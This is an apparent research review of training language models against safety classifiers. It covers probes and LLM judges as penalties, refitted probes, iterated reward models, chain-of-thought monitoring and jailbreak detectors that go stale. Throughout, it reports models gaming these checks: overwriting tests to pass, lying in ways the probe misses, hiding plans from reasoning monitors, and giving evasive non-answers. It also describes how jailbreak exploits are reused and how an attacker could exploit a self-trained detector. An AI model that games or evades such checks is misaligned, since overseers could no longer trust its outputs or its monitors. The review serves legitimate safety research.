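Part of the explanation is that cheating still earned more reward than honesty. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points. An honest attempt earned 0.5 points for code that ran and another 3 if it was correct, which happened about 35% of the time, for an average of 1.55. If a classifier judges both cheating and honest answers correctly 90% of the time, the 3-point penalty for flagged answers reduces these averages to 0.8 for cheating and 1.25 for honesty. The two averages are equal when the classifier is about 83% accurate.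 The probe caught only 51% of cheating in advance tests and wrongly flagged 10% of honest answers, which gives averages of 1.97 for cheating and 1.26 for honesty. A model could therefore have kept cheating without learning anything about that probe.

The judge's result is harder to explain this way. It caught 67% of cheating and wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest answers, so cheating and honesty should have earned almost the same average reward, at 1.48 and 1.45 points. Wong and colleagues compared the judge with simulated classifiers, made by flipping a share of the true labels at random. With a simulated classifier of 70% accuracy, cheating should earn 1.4 points and honesty only 0.65. Yet the simulated classifiers with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than the real ones at suppressing cheating and preserving honest performance. The real judge's errors followed patterns, so the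 model could earn more than the average by learning to cheat in ways the judge tended to miss. It couldn't do this with the simulated classifiers because their errors were random.

The judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training in the first three runs. Three other judges not used in training also lost accuracy on the same answers, by 34% (DeepSeek V4 Flash), 33% (Kimi K2.5) and 30% (GLM 5.1). The confidence intervals are wide, from 14% to 51% for Kimi, but all three exclude zero. A developer who trains against one judge therefore can't rely on a similar one for an independent check.

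More capable judges were more robust when Wong and colleagues used them in training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had nearly the same accuracy beforehand, 85% and 86%, but the model honestly solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with GLM and 12.7% with Qwen. The judges' accuracy on a fixed test set did not reveal this difference. Letting the judge reason before its verdict improved Qwen's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM's, so it doesn't reliably help.

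### Does the probe still work after training?

A probe can lose recall because the model writes different text or because its activations for the same text have changed. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues ran the trained model's answers through both the trained model and the original one and compared the probe's scores. Early in training, the model cheated in ways that the probe would have missed on the original model too. Later, the activations also changed, and the probe scored the same answers an average of 0.24 lower on the trained model than on the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary reward penalty was enough to cause this, even though it sends no gradients through the probe's weights.

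During one training run, a probe's recall on a stored set of cheating answers fell from 89% to 48%, yet the run looked like a success. The developers had set the probe's threshold so low that it flagged about 60% of the model's answers at first, all of them wrongly, because the model wasn't cheating. By the end of training, the flags had almost disappeared and the model still wasn't cheating.

Other experiments suggest that a reward penalty usually does much less damage than a loss differentiated through the probe. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained monitors on the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, before it had learned to cheat at programming. Their main monitor is a small network that condenses the activations so far into a single state and computes a cheating score from it. They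 froze each monitor, trained the policy model against it for 720 steps, then ran 553 stored answers, 278 of which involved cheating, through the trained model. Replaying old answers tests whether the monitor can still detect cheating even if the trained model no longer produces it.

Fel and colleagues made similar comparisons in two settings. In a number game called Countdown, the model could peek at a forbidden file that contained the target. In the other setting, two chat models answered harmful requests. The results agree on the size of the difference:

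| Test of the original classifier | Before training | After a reward penalty | After a differentiated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu, stored cheating answers flagged | All | Nearly all | None |
| Fel and colleagues, peeking, balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.57 |
| Fel and colleagues, harmful answers, AUROC | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.58–0.64 |

The differentiated loss in the top row disabled all four kinds of monitor that Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried, in all three seeds. It also did so in two runs where cheating stayed near zero, so good behaviour did not show that the monitor still worked. The first two columns of that row describe the main monitor, but a linear probe also flagged nearly all the stored examples of cheating after training with a reward penalty.

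The main monitor's threshold no longer worked, but its scores still separated cheating tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.993. A developer with labelled examples could probably have restored the monitor by choosing a new threshold. Fel and colleagues' probes also stopped ranking answers correctly. After 400 updates on one model, AUROC fell to 0.30, so harmful answers usually scored below safe ones. A newly fitted linear probe still separated them, with an AUROC of at least 0.83.

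The reward penalty's mild effect in these tests seems to conflict with the shifted activations that Wong and colleagues found. The reason may be how long the penalty kept firing, since a penalty changes the model only while it differs between answers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor had few false positives and cheating soon became rare, so it had little to penalise. In the run with the very low threshold, false alarms kept penalising honest answers, and training could reduce those penalties only by lowering the probe's scores. An experiment could test this explanation by varying the false-positive rate while holding the probe fixed.

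### When penalties made the model more honest

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, measured how the outcome depends on the detector's recall. They built 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one, and trained a lie-detecting probe on 5% of them. The probe then influenced the preference labels for the rest. A lie scored 2 if the probe missed it and −1 if the probe caught it, while a truthful answer scored 1.

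Suppose the probe has recall *r* and the model lies without regard to which lies the probe misses. The average reward for a lie is then 2(1 − *r*) − *r* = 2 − 3*r*, so honesty has a higher reward once recall exceeds a third. But models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, lied in more than 85% of answers even when recall was around 70%, because they had learned to produce the lies that the probe missed. The evaluation used the original model's activations, so the models had changed what they wrote rather than how they represented it. When recall exceeded about 90%, GRPO produced mostly honest models.

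The training method mattered as much as recall. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a fixed set of answer pairs instead of the model's own attempts, and it kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic levels of recall. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to the lack of exploration, since a GRPO model tries several answers to each question and learns which ones score well, while a DPO model sees only one pair. The same limitation may also make DPO worse at learning the task itself, which this dataset doesn't measure.

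A KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from a reference model, also helped. When the probe's recall was near 70%, models trained with a weak penalty told undetected lies about 90% of the time, and strengthening the penalty brought lying close to zero. When recall was near 91%, the penalty's strength made much less difference. The reference model was a version of Llama 3.1 that already tended to be honest. Staying close to a dishonest reference model would presumably preserve its dishonesty.

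Harmful behaviour also spreads less when the legitimate task is easier, because a model that often succeeds honestly gains less from cheating. On the hard programming problems, every run without a classifier ended in cheating. On an easier set, 60% did, and cheating began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier set barely changed the results, so the easier problems prevented some cheating rather than just delaying it.

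Wong and colleagues used these lessons to redesign the penalties for the other two tasks. They lowered thresholds to raise recall and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a stronger judge or, when the classifier was a probe, dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them. In medical chats, the model agreed with wrong diagnoses 22 to 23 percentage points less often than after training without a classifier, and about as often as a model trained without the loophole. In biographies, the redesigned judge reduced the cheating rate by 86 points, but the redesigned probe by only 9. That probe had caught 68% of the invented facts in its training data but caught only about 30% of the cheating that emerged.

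The monitors in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's reward-penalty runs did better still. Cheating stayed near zero for all 720 steps in all three seeds, and the model solved a larger share of problems honestly than it did in unguided training. A simple linear probe worked about as well as the main monitor. With a differentiated loss, the main monitor suppressed cheating for roughly 300 steps, but cheating later returned in every seed.

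Penalties on harmful answers can also work. Fel and colleagues calculated a reward from a frozen copy of the original model and reduced average harmfulness scores from about 0.70 to 0.01 on both chat models. But the trained models also refused 14% to 20% of a set of safe requests that sounded alarming. With much longer training, they began to give moralising speeches or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were useless. Similarly, in programming, 40% of runs with the largest graded penalty ended with answers that solved almost nothing. When the flag rate falls, evaluators therefore need to check both harmfulness and usefulness.

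### Dropping flagged answers

With probes, removing flagged answers from training is gentler in some ways than penalising them. When Wong and colleagues removed the answers the probe flagged, the activations didn't shift, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the beginning. With the judge, removing answers was no better than penalising them.

Perfect labels didn't always prevent cheating either. In one experiment, the developers used the true labels to remove every instance of cheating, and cheating still took hold in four of ten runs. They counted an answer as cheating only if it successfully overwrote the tests and didn't also solve the problem. Answers that tried and failed to overwrite the tests, or that overwrote them but also solved the problem, stayed in the training data. Training reinforced some of these answers, and overwriting tests became more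 common. Removing cheating answers only denied them a reward, whereas a penalty would have scored them below other answers.

Fel and colleagues found much the same in the Countdown game. Dropping every answer in which the model peeked at the file prevented peeking in only one of three runs, while each probe-based penalty prevented it in every run.

Filtering data before training can fail for a different reason. Fel and colleagues tried to stop the open model OLMo 3 from becoming more sycophantic, meaning more willing to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. An LLM judge labelled fewer than 1% of the training answers as sycophantic, and removing 30,000 preference pairs flagged by a probe reduced the behaviour only slightly. The training pairs contrasted a strong model's answers with a weaker model's, and the strong model was over ten times as sycophantic. The policy model may have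 learned the tendency from differences spread across many pairs, none of which looked sycophantic alone. If so, a filter that judges one example at a time has almost nothing to remove.

Each of these experiments covers one training run. The worked example suggests that several generations of fine-tuning on filtered logs would reduce recall further, but the size of the effect depends on how far the model generalises beyond the examples it copies.

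Choosing checkpoints by a classifier's score carries the risk in the earlier example, and testing on a second set of prompts only partly controls it. Fel and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest harmfulness score on one set of prompts, subject to limits on lost usefulness and refusals, then tested it on harmful prompts they hadn't used for the choice. The scores stayed low, between 0.01 and 0.03, so the first result wasn't just luck with particular prompts. But the same judge scored both sets. If the judge missed some kind of harmful answer in the first set, it would have missed that kind in the second too, and only a different judge or human reviewers could have found the mistake.

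### Classifiers that read the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use LLM judges to check it for signs of misconduct. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues published early evidence that training could undermine this monitoring. When they penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, the model could keep cheating while its reasoning stopped revealing it. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that penalties on the output alone can have a similar effect.

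Further training may reverse the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that encourages the reasoning to retain as much information as possible about the model's output, without specifying which behaviour a monitor should look for. This substantially restored monitoring in models where direct pressure from a monitor had degraded it.

Developers have also exposed reasoning to the reward by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that gave the reward function access to about 8% of the reasoning during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI made a similar mistake with the LLM graders that help set rewards for some of its models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes.

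OpenAI found no measurable harm from accidentally grading its models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. Letting the grader see the reasoning had no clear effect on its scores, and a standard measure of how well monitors can use the reasoning stayed fairly constant. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judges that this evidence removes about 80% of the concern the accident raised. The evidence can't exclude a narrower effect. If a model occasionally mentioned a dangerous goal and the grader lowered its score only in those cases, training could remove those mentions without changing the overall measure. Reinforcement learning at a large company may also involve so much data that even a tiny affected fraction is larger than most published experiments.

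OpenAI used software to scan past training runs and found graders that had access to the model's reasoning. A developer who wants to keep a safety classifier independent of training could use a similar scan to find where the classifier's verdicts influence training, including through data filters and checkpoint selection.

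## Does updating the classifier during training work better than freezing it?

In the most direct comparison so far, updating the classifier worked much better than freezing it. Researchers trained language models to lower the score of an activation probe. When the probe was frozen, the models reached safe scores but kept answering harmful requests. When it was refitted after every training step, they rarely gave harmful answers. Developers have been retraining reward models, the learned scorers that guide much chatbot training, for longer. Updating usually helps there too, but bad labels can cancel the benefit, and a new reward model may come too late to correct a policy model that has already learned to exploit the old one.

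### A training loop with a moving probe

A team at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen made the comparison in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. The probe was the only safety signal in the training, and each step had four parts:

1. The policy model answered 16 prompts, half of them harmful.
2. The probe scored every token of the answers from the activations at one layer.
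3. The training software adjusted the policy model, through a LoRA adapter, to lower those scores.
4. The software ran a fixed set of labelled answers through the adjusted model and refitted the probe to the new activations.

The frozen runs left out the fourth part. Each refit started from the probe's current weights in the continuously updated runs, while the retrained runs fitted a new probe from scratch. The labelled set stayed the same throughout, with 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails.

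For a single probe, training reduced this quantity:

loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + *z*) + β × KL

Here *z* is the probe's score before squashing, which is positive when the probe flags a token. The first term is a hinge loss. A token with *z* = 0.5 contributes 1.5, a token with *z* = −0.4 contributes 0.6, and a token at −1 or lower contributes nothing, so training stops lowering the scores of tokens that are already well on the harmless side. The second term, the KL anchor, penalizes KL divergence from the original model on a set of ordinary, harmless exchanges, and β sets its strength. Without an anchor, the model could lower its scores by losing the ability to answer anything.

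The team also tried a group of 16 non-linear probes, which flags a token if any one of the 16 does.

### Safe scores, harmful answers

Both models in the main experiment answered harmful requests freely at the start. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 had not been trained to refuse, and the team had removed Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusals. Training lasted up to 50 steps. Among the checkpoints from each run that kept at least 95% of the model's original usefulness, the team chose the one with the least harmful answers and tested it on 40 new harmful requests. An LLM judge rated the answers on the StrongREJECT scale, from 0 (no help with the harmful request) to 1 (full help).

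| Probe during training | Mistral, one linear probe | Mistral, 16 probes | Llama, one linear probe | Llama, 16 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

With only 40 requests, the differences between updating and retraining are too small and inconsistent to rank the two. Both differ from freezing by a large margin in every column.

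In the frozen runs, the hinge loss fell to zero, so the probe scored almost every token as clearly harmless. Training had shifted the activations of both harmful and harmless answers toward lower probe scores, until the probe classified even the harmful ones as harmless. The two groups of activations stayed separate, so the failure resembles the threshold drift that an ordinary model update can cause by accident.

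Refitting probably works because it closes this shortcut. If all the activations shift by the same amount, those of the labelled harmful answers shift too, and the refitted boundary moves with them. The model can then keep the loss down only by writing answers whose activations resemble those of the labelled harmless answers. The updated probes' directions turned by up to about 90° during training.

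The advantage also held under two jailbreak methods, appending an optimised string to the request and writing the opening words of the model's answer for it. Models trained with updated probes scored between 0.01 and 0.14, and those trained with frozen probes scored between 0.32 and 0.64. But the attacks did not target the probe training, and an attacker who knew about it might do better.

To improve honesty, the team trained Qwen3-14B against deception probes and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with an updated linear probe, 70% with 16 non-linear probes and 75% with a group of linear probes. With only 100 prompts, the improvement over the original model is probably real, but the ranking of the three detectors could be due to chance.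 The result supports training on updated probes, but it doesn't show that the updates were necessary, because the team reported no honesty runs with frozen probes.

Freezing doesn't always fail. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, using frozen monitors as reward penalties held cheating near zero. The Zurich and Tübingen team instead differentiated the loss through the probe. The team did not test updated probes as a reward penalty, so it is unclear whether updating would help in that setup.

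### How far the probe result reaches

The models often became harmless without explicitly refusing. At the chosen checkpoints of the updated runs, at most 1% of answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" is a very flavourful dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers were programs with the working parts missing, and many, especially from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. All of these get low StrongREJECT scores, but a deployer would prefer a clear refusal. The models refused at most 6% of XSTest's safe but alarming prompts, though counting refusals may miss answers that change the subject. With the updated linear probe, instruction-following accuracy also fell, from 45% to 39% on Mistral and from 58% to 51% on Llama.

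The result is also limited because refitting reuses the same 1,500 labelled answers. This fits the probe to how the current model represents those answers, but adds no examples of anything new the model has started to write. If the model found a form of harmful answer that BeaverTails lacks, refitting might not help. A text classifier would gain nothing from this kind of refit and would need new outputs with new labels, since the words of the old answers stay the same.

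The safety gain was also fragile. After the team fine-tuned the probe-trained Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness score of the model trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, as measured by a newer version of the judge, while the score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its original safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. Probe training may have made the model safer through a small change to the weights that later training overwrote, though the team did not test this. A developer who keeps fine-tuning the policy model would probably have to repeat the probe training each time.

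The experiment is therefore good evidence for refitting a probe that supplies a training loss, at least over a few dozen steps on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence for doing so in a long reinforcement learning run on a large model that already refuses most harmful requests.

### Why an early reward model misjudges later answers

Reward models give a longer view of the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a developer trains a reward model *R* to predict which answer they prefer:

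P(A preferred to B) = σ(*R*(A) − *R*(B))

The policy model then learns to write answers that *R* scores highly. As it does, its answers become less like the reward model's training examples, which came from an earlier version of the policy model.

Suppose the early answers are 20 to 100 words long, and people prefer the longer ones because they are more complete. A simple reward model learns to score longer answers higher. The policy model then starts writing 500-word answers, which people find tedious, yet the reward model scores them higher than the earlier ones. Collecting more comparisons of short answers would only reinforce the mistake.

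*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows mathematically that even unlimited comparisons of a policy model's early answers can leave a reward model that misjudges later ones. A reward model too simple to match human preferences everywhere learns the best fit for the answers in its training data, and a different fit would be better once the policy model writes different answers. Researchers call the result over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls.

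### Collecting fresh comparisons

The obvious remedy is to label the new answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes doing this roughly every week at Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked to the latest models and chose between pairs of answers. The team added these comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on all of them, and used those reward models to train new policy models. Since reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, the team deployed several versions at once to keep the data varied.

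One experiment tested whether the benefit came simply from more data. It used two training sets of about 44,000 comparisons each, one from early models and the other split evenly between early and later data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy model from the mixed set. The experiment covered only helpfulness, but it is good evidence that the source of the labels matters as well as their number.

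Bai and colleagues also found that their latest reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between early answers, 70% between answers from an intermediate method, and 67% between answers from the newest models. It had trained on all three kinds, so its accuracy probably fell because better answers are harder to tell apart, not because it was out of date. A safety classifier can likewise become less accurate on a new model's outputs because they are harder to judge, and updating it may then recover only part of the lost accuracy.

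In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of reward model retraining. In each round, the policy model answered 1,000 instructions, a separate reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the answers in place of humans, and the team trained a new reward model and optimised the policy against it. Using a model as the labeller let the team measure the "true" score throughout. The policy model had 410 million parameters, and the reward models they trained had 70 or 160 million.

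In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance, even when each reward model was trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons. Fresh data therefore helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, probably because it provided both fresh data and more data. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

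The policy model's starting point also mattered. The most reliable method restarted the model from the original fine-tuned checkpoint in every round. When the team continued from the previous round's policy instead, the model often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, and its average true score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. If the same holds for safety classifiers, a developer who finds that the policy model has learned to evade one should consider returning the model to an earlier checkpoint as well as updating the classifier.

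Repeated retraining also may not converge. Wolf and colleagues draw on a theory of predictions that change what they predict, which guarantees steady convergence if, among other conditions, a small change in the scorer causes only a small change in the outputs. Reinforcement learning generally breaks that condition, since a slightly different reward can favour a very different policy.

### Correcting the scorer without new labels

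Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues tried to get more from the old ones. Their method, off-policy correction, gives more weight to the old pairs that the current policy model would be most likely to write:

weight = [*p*_now(A) × *p*_now(B)] / [*p*_then(A) × *p*_then(B)]

If the current model is twice as likely as the early one to write answer A and three times as likely to write answer B, the pair gets a weight of six. The developer retrains the reward model with these weights, continues training the policy model, and repeats.

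On a summarisation task, summaries from a policy model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary training and 73.6% after training with two corrections, again as judged by a larger reward model. When GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the labels and judged the results, the corrections raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

Much of this gain may come from moving the KL anchor rather than from updating the reward model. After each correction, the method requires the policy to stay close to its latest version instead of the original. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons, moving the anchor alone won 67.5%, and the full method with two corrections won 71.7%, so about two thirds of the improvement came without any change to the reward model. The weights on the pairs were also nearly equal. To keep a few pairs from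 dominating, the method raised each weight to the power 0.001, so a pair a million times as likely as before would count only about 1.4% more.

Reweighting the old data can emphasise examples that resemble the new outputs, but it can't add examples of a kind of harm that the data never contained.

Another approach updates the reward model alongside the policy. *Cooper* (2025) describes a test on mathematics problems. With a fixed reward model, accuracy collapsed at around step 120 of training, from 58% to below 52%, while the reward jumped to nearly its maximum. With a reward model updated during training, accuracy reached 58.05% and the reward stayed near 0.5. Peak accuracy was almost the same in both cases, so a developer with reliable test answers could have kept the fixed reward model and stopped training early, but safety training rarely has such a clear signal for when to stop.

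### When updating goes wrong

Updating the classifier during training can reinforce its errors. Suppose the classifier misses harmful answers written as fiction, and the policy model starts writing more of them. If the developer uses the old classifier to label these answers, the next classifier will learn that harmful fiction is safe. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that retrains the reward model on the policy's new answers with synthetic labels. The method did worse than ordinary training in three of four settings. In one of these, summarization with Qwen2.5 1.5B, its win rate was 72.8%, compared with 80.5% for ordinary training.

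Taking labels from outside the training loop keeps an updated classifier from learning its own mistakes. Bai and colleagues did this with crowdworkers. The probe experiment did it with BeaverTails labels, which never depended on the probe, but because those labels were fixed, they also left the probe unable to detect new kinds of harm.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes policy models that learned certain habits to raise their scores from a reward model in clinical counselling and creative writing. Retraining the reward model on these habits did not stop the exploitation, and its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. Adding a separate penalty for each habit as it appeared worked better, producing higher-quality answers over longer training. This is still a form of updating, but it targets specific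 current failures and can only start after a habit shows up in the model's answers.

A scorer that improves alongside one policy model may also fail on another, because it learns to correct the mistakes that the first model exploits and a new model may find different ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a finding by McKinney and colleagues that reward functions learned during training could fail to train a new policy from scratch. The paper's own repaired reward functions mostly did work for new policies. Longer training improved the results in a simulation of pandemic control, but in a simulation of blood glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. A developer should therefore retest an updated classifier before using it with a new policy model or a much longer training run.

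Wolf and colleagues' best method restarted the policy each round, and each new reward model still trained it well. This is only partly reassuring, because every policy began from the same checkpoint, which is an easier test than switching to a different model.

### Should developers train on probes at all?

Some researchers object to any training that uses signals from a model's internals. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique". They worry that training on a probe destroys its value as an independent check, because fewer warning signs could then mean either better behaviour or evasion.

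Neel Nanda, who worked with Wong on the reward-hacking experiments, defends research on the technique in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* (2026). All training optimises some imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and Nanda sees no basic reason to allow training on a model's behaviour but forbid training on its internals. Internals may also reveal things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it recognised a test. Nanda also doubts that probes are yet reliable enough as an independent check for losing them to be a decisive objection.

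Nanda worries more about regularly updated probes than frozen ones. A model that learns to evade a frozen probe may still represent the unwanted behaviour in a form that a new probe can find. Repeated refitting blocks each new way of evading the probe, which could eventually push the model towards representations that no simple probe can read.

The Zurich and Tübingen team found little sign of this. New linear probes fitted after training detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. The range was the same whether training used frozen or updated probes. For deception, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 originally. In the retrained runs, harmfulness became slightly harder to detect in some later layers, and for Mistral trained with 16 updated probes, AUROC on one of four datasets fell from 0.97 to 0.91.

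These results weaken the case for a blanket ban, but 50 steps may be too few to produce the damage that Nanda expects. Readability can also decline without training against a probe, as it did in Ravulapalli and Chadha's coding run. A fair test would run probe training for thousands of steps and regularly fit new probes of several kinds. Until then, a developer can audit the model with a second detector kept out of training, although that detector may also lose accuracy if it is similar to the first, as did the judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training.

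## What do jailbreak records show about a detector that is never updated?

A jailbreak detector that is never updated gets slowly worse, at least on the longest public record, where one detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% between February and December 2023. This can happen even if the policy model stays the same, because people change their prompts.

A jailbreak prompt combines an exploit, the wording that gets round the model's training, with a payload, the harmful request. A universal jailbreak is an exploit that works with many payloads, so one person can write it and thousands can reuse it. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), a non-universal jailbreak works for only one or a few prompts.

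### Ten months of dated attacks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated. The harmless prompts are real queries from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites. An earlier dataset listed 2,674 distinct prompts from these sources as jailbreaks, but the team rejected about two thirds of them, many because they worked for only one purpose.

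The other 3,000 jailbreaks are partly simulated. JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, let users vote exploits up or down. From 188 archived copies of the site, the team extracted 76 exploits and estimated each one's net votes on every day. They then simulated ten jailbreaks per day, each equally likely to come from a novice or an experienced user. A novice picks an exploit with a probability proportional to its votes, while an experienced user goes by how fast its votes are rising. If one exploit has 300 votes and gains 2 a day, and another has 100 and gains 18, the novice picks the first one 75% of the time and the experienced user picks it 10% of the time. The first exploit would therefore supply 42.5% of that day's jailbreaks on average.

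Finally, the team gave every jailbreak that lacked a payload its own harmful request, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the requests.

The votes are real, but they only approximate how often people used each exploit. The team also dated each exploit from the day its votes peaked and ignored everything before that, so exploits appear in the record later, and probably more suddenly, than they did in reality.

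### What the frozen detector missed

The team fine-tuned the detector, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, on the first month of prompts with human labels, then ran it unchanged on the remaining nine months. With the threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate, its recall was 95.8% over the whole test and 94.5% in the last month. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall was 98.0% over the whole test and 97.5% in the last month.

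The record contains roughly 390 jailbreaks a month, so a miss rate of 5.5% is about 20 prompts a month. Since 76 exploits account for three quarters of the jailbreaks, one or two unfamiliar exploits could cause most of those misses. The decline is probably real, but its size depends on which exploits happened to become popular in 2023.

A miss rate of 5.5% can also understate what an attacker gains. Someone who finds an exploit the detector misses can reuse it with other payloads and share it, so one gap can let through many requests.

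Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector, or at least don't design prompts to get past it. The votes on JailbreakChat reflect which exploits worked on the chatbots of the time. If this detector had been guarding those chatbots, users would have voted for the exploits it missed, and its miss rate would probably have risen faster.

The detector reads only prompts, and the team treated the policy model as fixed. They also left out attacks spanning several messages and most attacks written for a single purpose. The result therefore measures only one cause of staleness, which is change in what people type, and only for one common kind of attack.

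### Retraining on its own verdicts

The team's remedy was self-training, in which the detector supplies its own labels. Each week had three steps:

1. The current detector labelled all of that week's prompts.
2. The team added those prompts to the training set and treated the labels as correct.
3. They retrained the detector on everything collected so far and used the new version for the following week.

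An updated detector that used human labels from only the first month had 99.7% recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 95.8% for the frozen detector. Retraining weekly with human labels for every prompt also gave 99.7%.

Self-training worked because the exploits changed slowly. Suppose the detector flags prompts that score above 0.5. Familiar exploits score 0.95, and each new generation scores 0.3 less than the one before until the detector has trained on it. The first new generation scores 0.65, so the detector labels it correctly, and retraining on those labels raises its score to 0.95. The second generation then scores 0.65 and is caught too, whereas a frozen detector would give it 0.35 and miss it. If attackers had jumped straight to the second generation, the self-trained detector would also have given it 0.35, labelled those prompts harmless, and been retrained to pass them.

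In the actual data, the frozen detector's scores for the hardest jailbreaks fell gradually over the months. The way the team built the record probably also helped detection, because each JailbreakChat exploit appears about 40 times on average, and a detector that catches an exploit once can learn wording that will recur.

Self-training was much less effective when the first detector was weaker. The team repeated the experiment with human labels for only the first week, and this time measured recall at a 0.3% false-positive rate:

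| Retraining | With the detector's own labels | With human labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Weekly | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Monthly | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Bimonthly | 95.5% | 99.6% |

The retraining interval hardly mattered when the detector learned from human labels. Retraining it monthly on its own labels didn't help, presumably because enough changed in a month to make many of those labels wrong. At a 1% false-positive rate, the self-trained detector had a recall of 97.5%, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector that was never updated.

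Attempts to save computation had similar results. Starting again from a full month of human labels, the team retrained the detector on only the half of the data it was least certain about. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 97.8%, compared with 99.8% for retraining on everything and 98.0% for no retraining. In another version, they trained only a small classification layer on top of an unchanged Llama model. Self-training lowered its recall from 96.4% to 95.6%, while human labels raised it to 99.9%, so the layer could learn the new attacks and the detector's own labels were the problem. The team ran each variation once, so a difference of half a point may be chance, but the large gaps between human labels and self-labels are less likely to be.

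An attacker who knew about self-training could exploit it. Each prompt that gets past the detector goes into the training set as a harmless example, which makes later attacks easier.

### A monitor for unfamiliar attacks

Self-training can't cope with a sudden change, so Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that tests what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. If the policy model's answer looks harmful, another language model separates the suspected exploit from its payload. The monitor then combines the exploit with ten known harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends the combined prompts to Mistral 7B, a small model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor flags the original prompt as a jailbreak. Counting types filters out prompts that produce the same harmful answer whatever the payload.

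At a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts and 95.9% of those that had produced a harmful answer, while the self-trained detector caught 99.8% of all attempts. The monitor did better on two families of machine-generated attack that were unlike anything in the record. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 79% of one family and 51% of the other, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%.

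The monitor also found three quarters of the harmful jailbreaks that the self-trained detector had missed in the original record. An analyst could label these jailbreaks correctly and add them to the detector's training set. But the monitor acts only after the policy model has answered, and it would probably miss an exploit that works on the policy model but not on Mistral.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a similar division of work, in which one classifier screens individual prompts and a second process checks whether incoming attacks still resemble known sources. The second process signals when the classifier needs recalibrating or a new source needs adding. Leong's score monitor detected a switch to real jailbreak text in 17 of 20 tests, though the switch was staged and did not follow the order in which the attacks had appeared.

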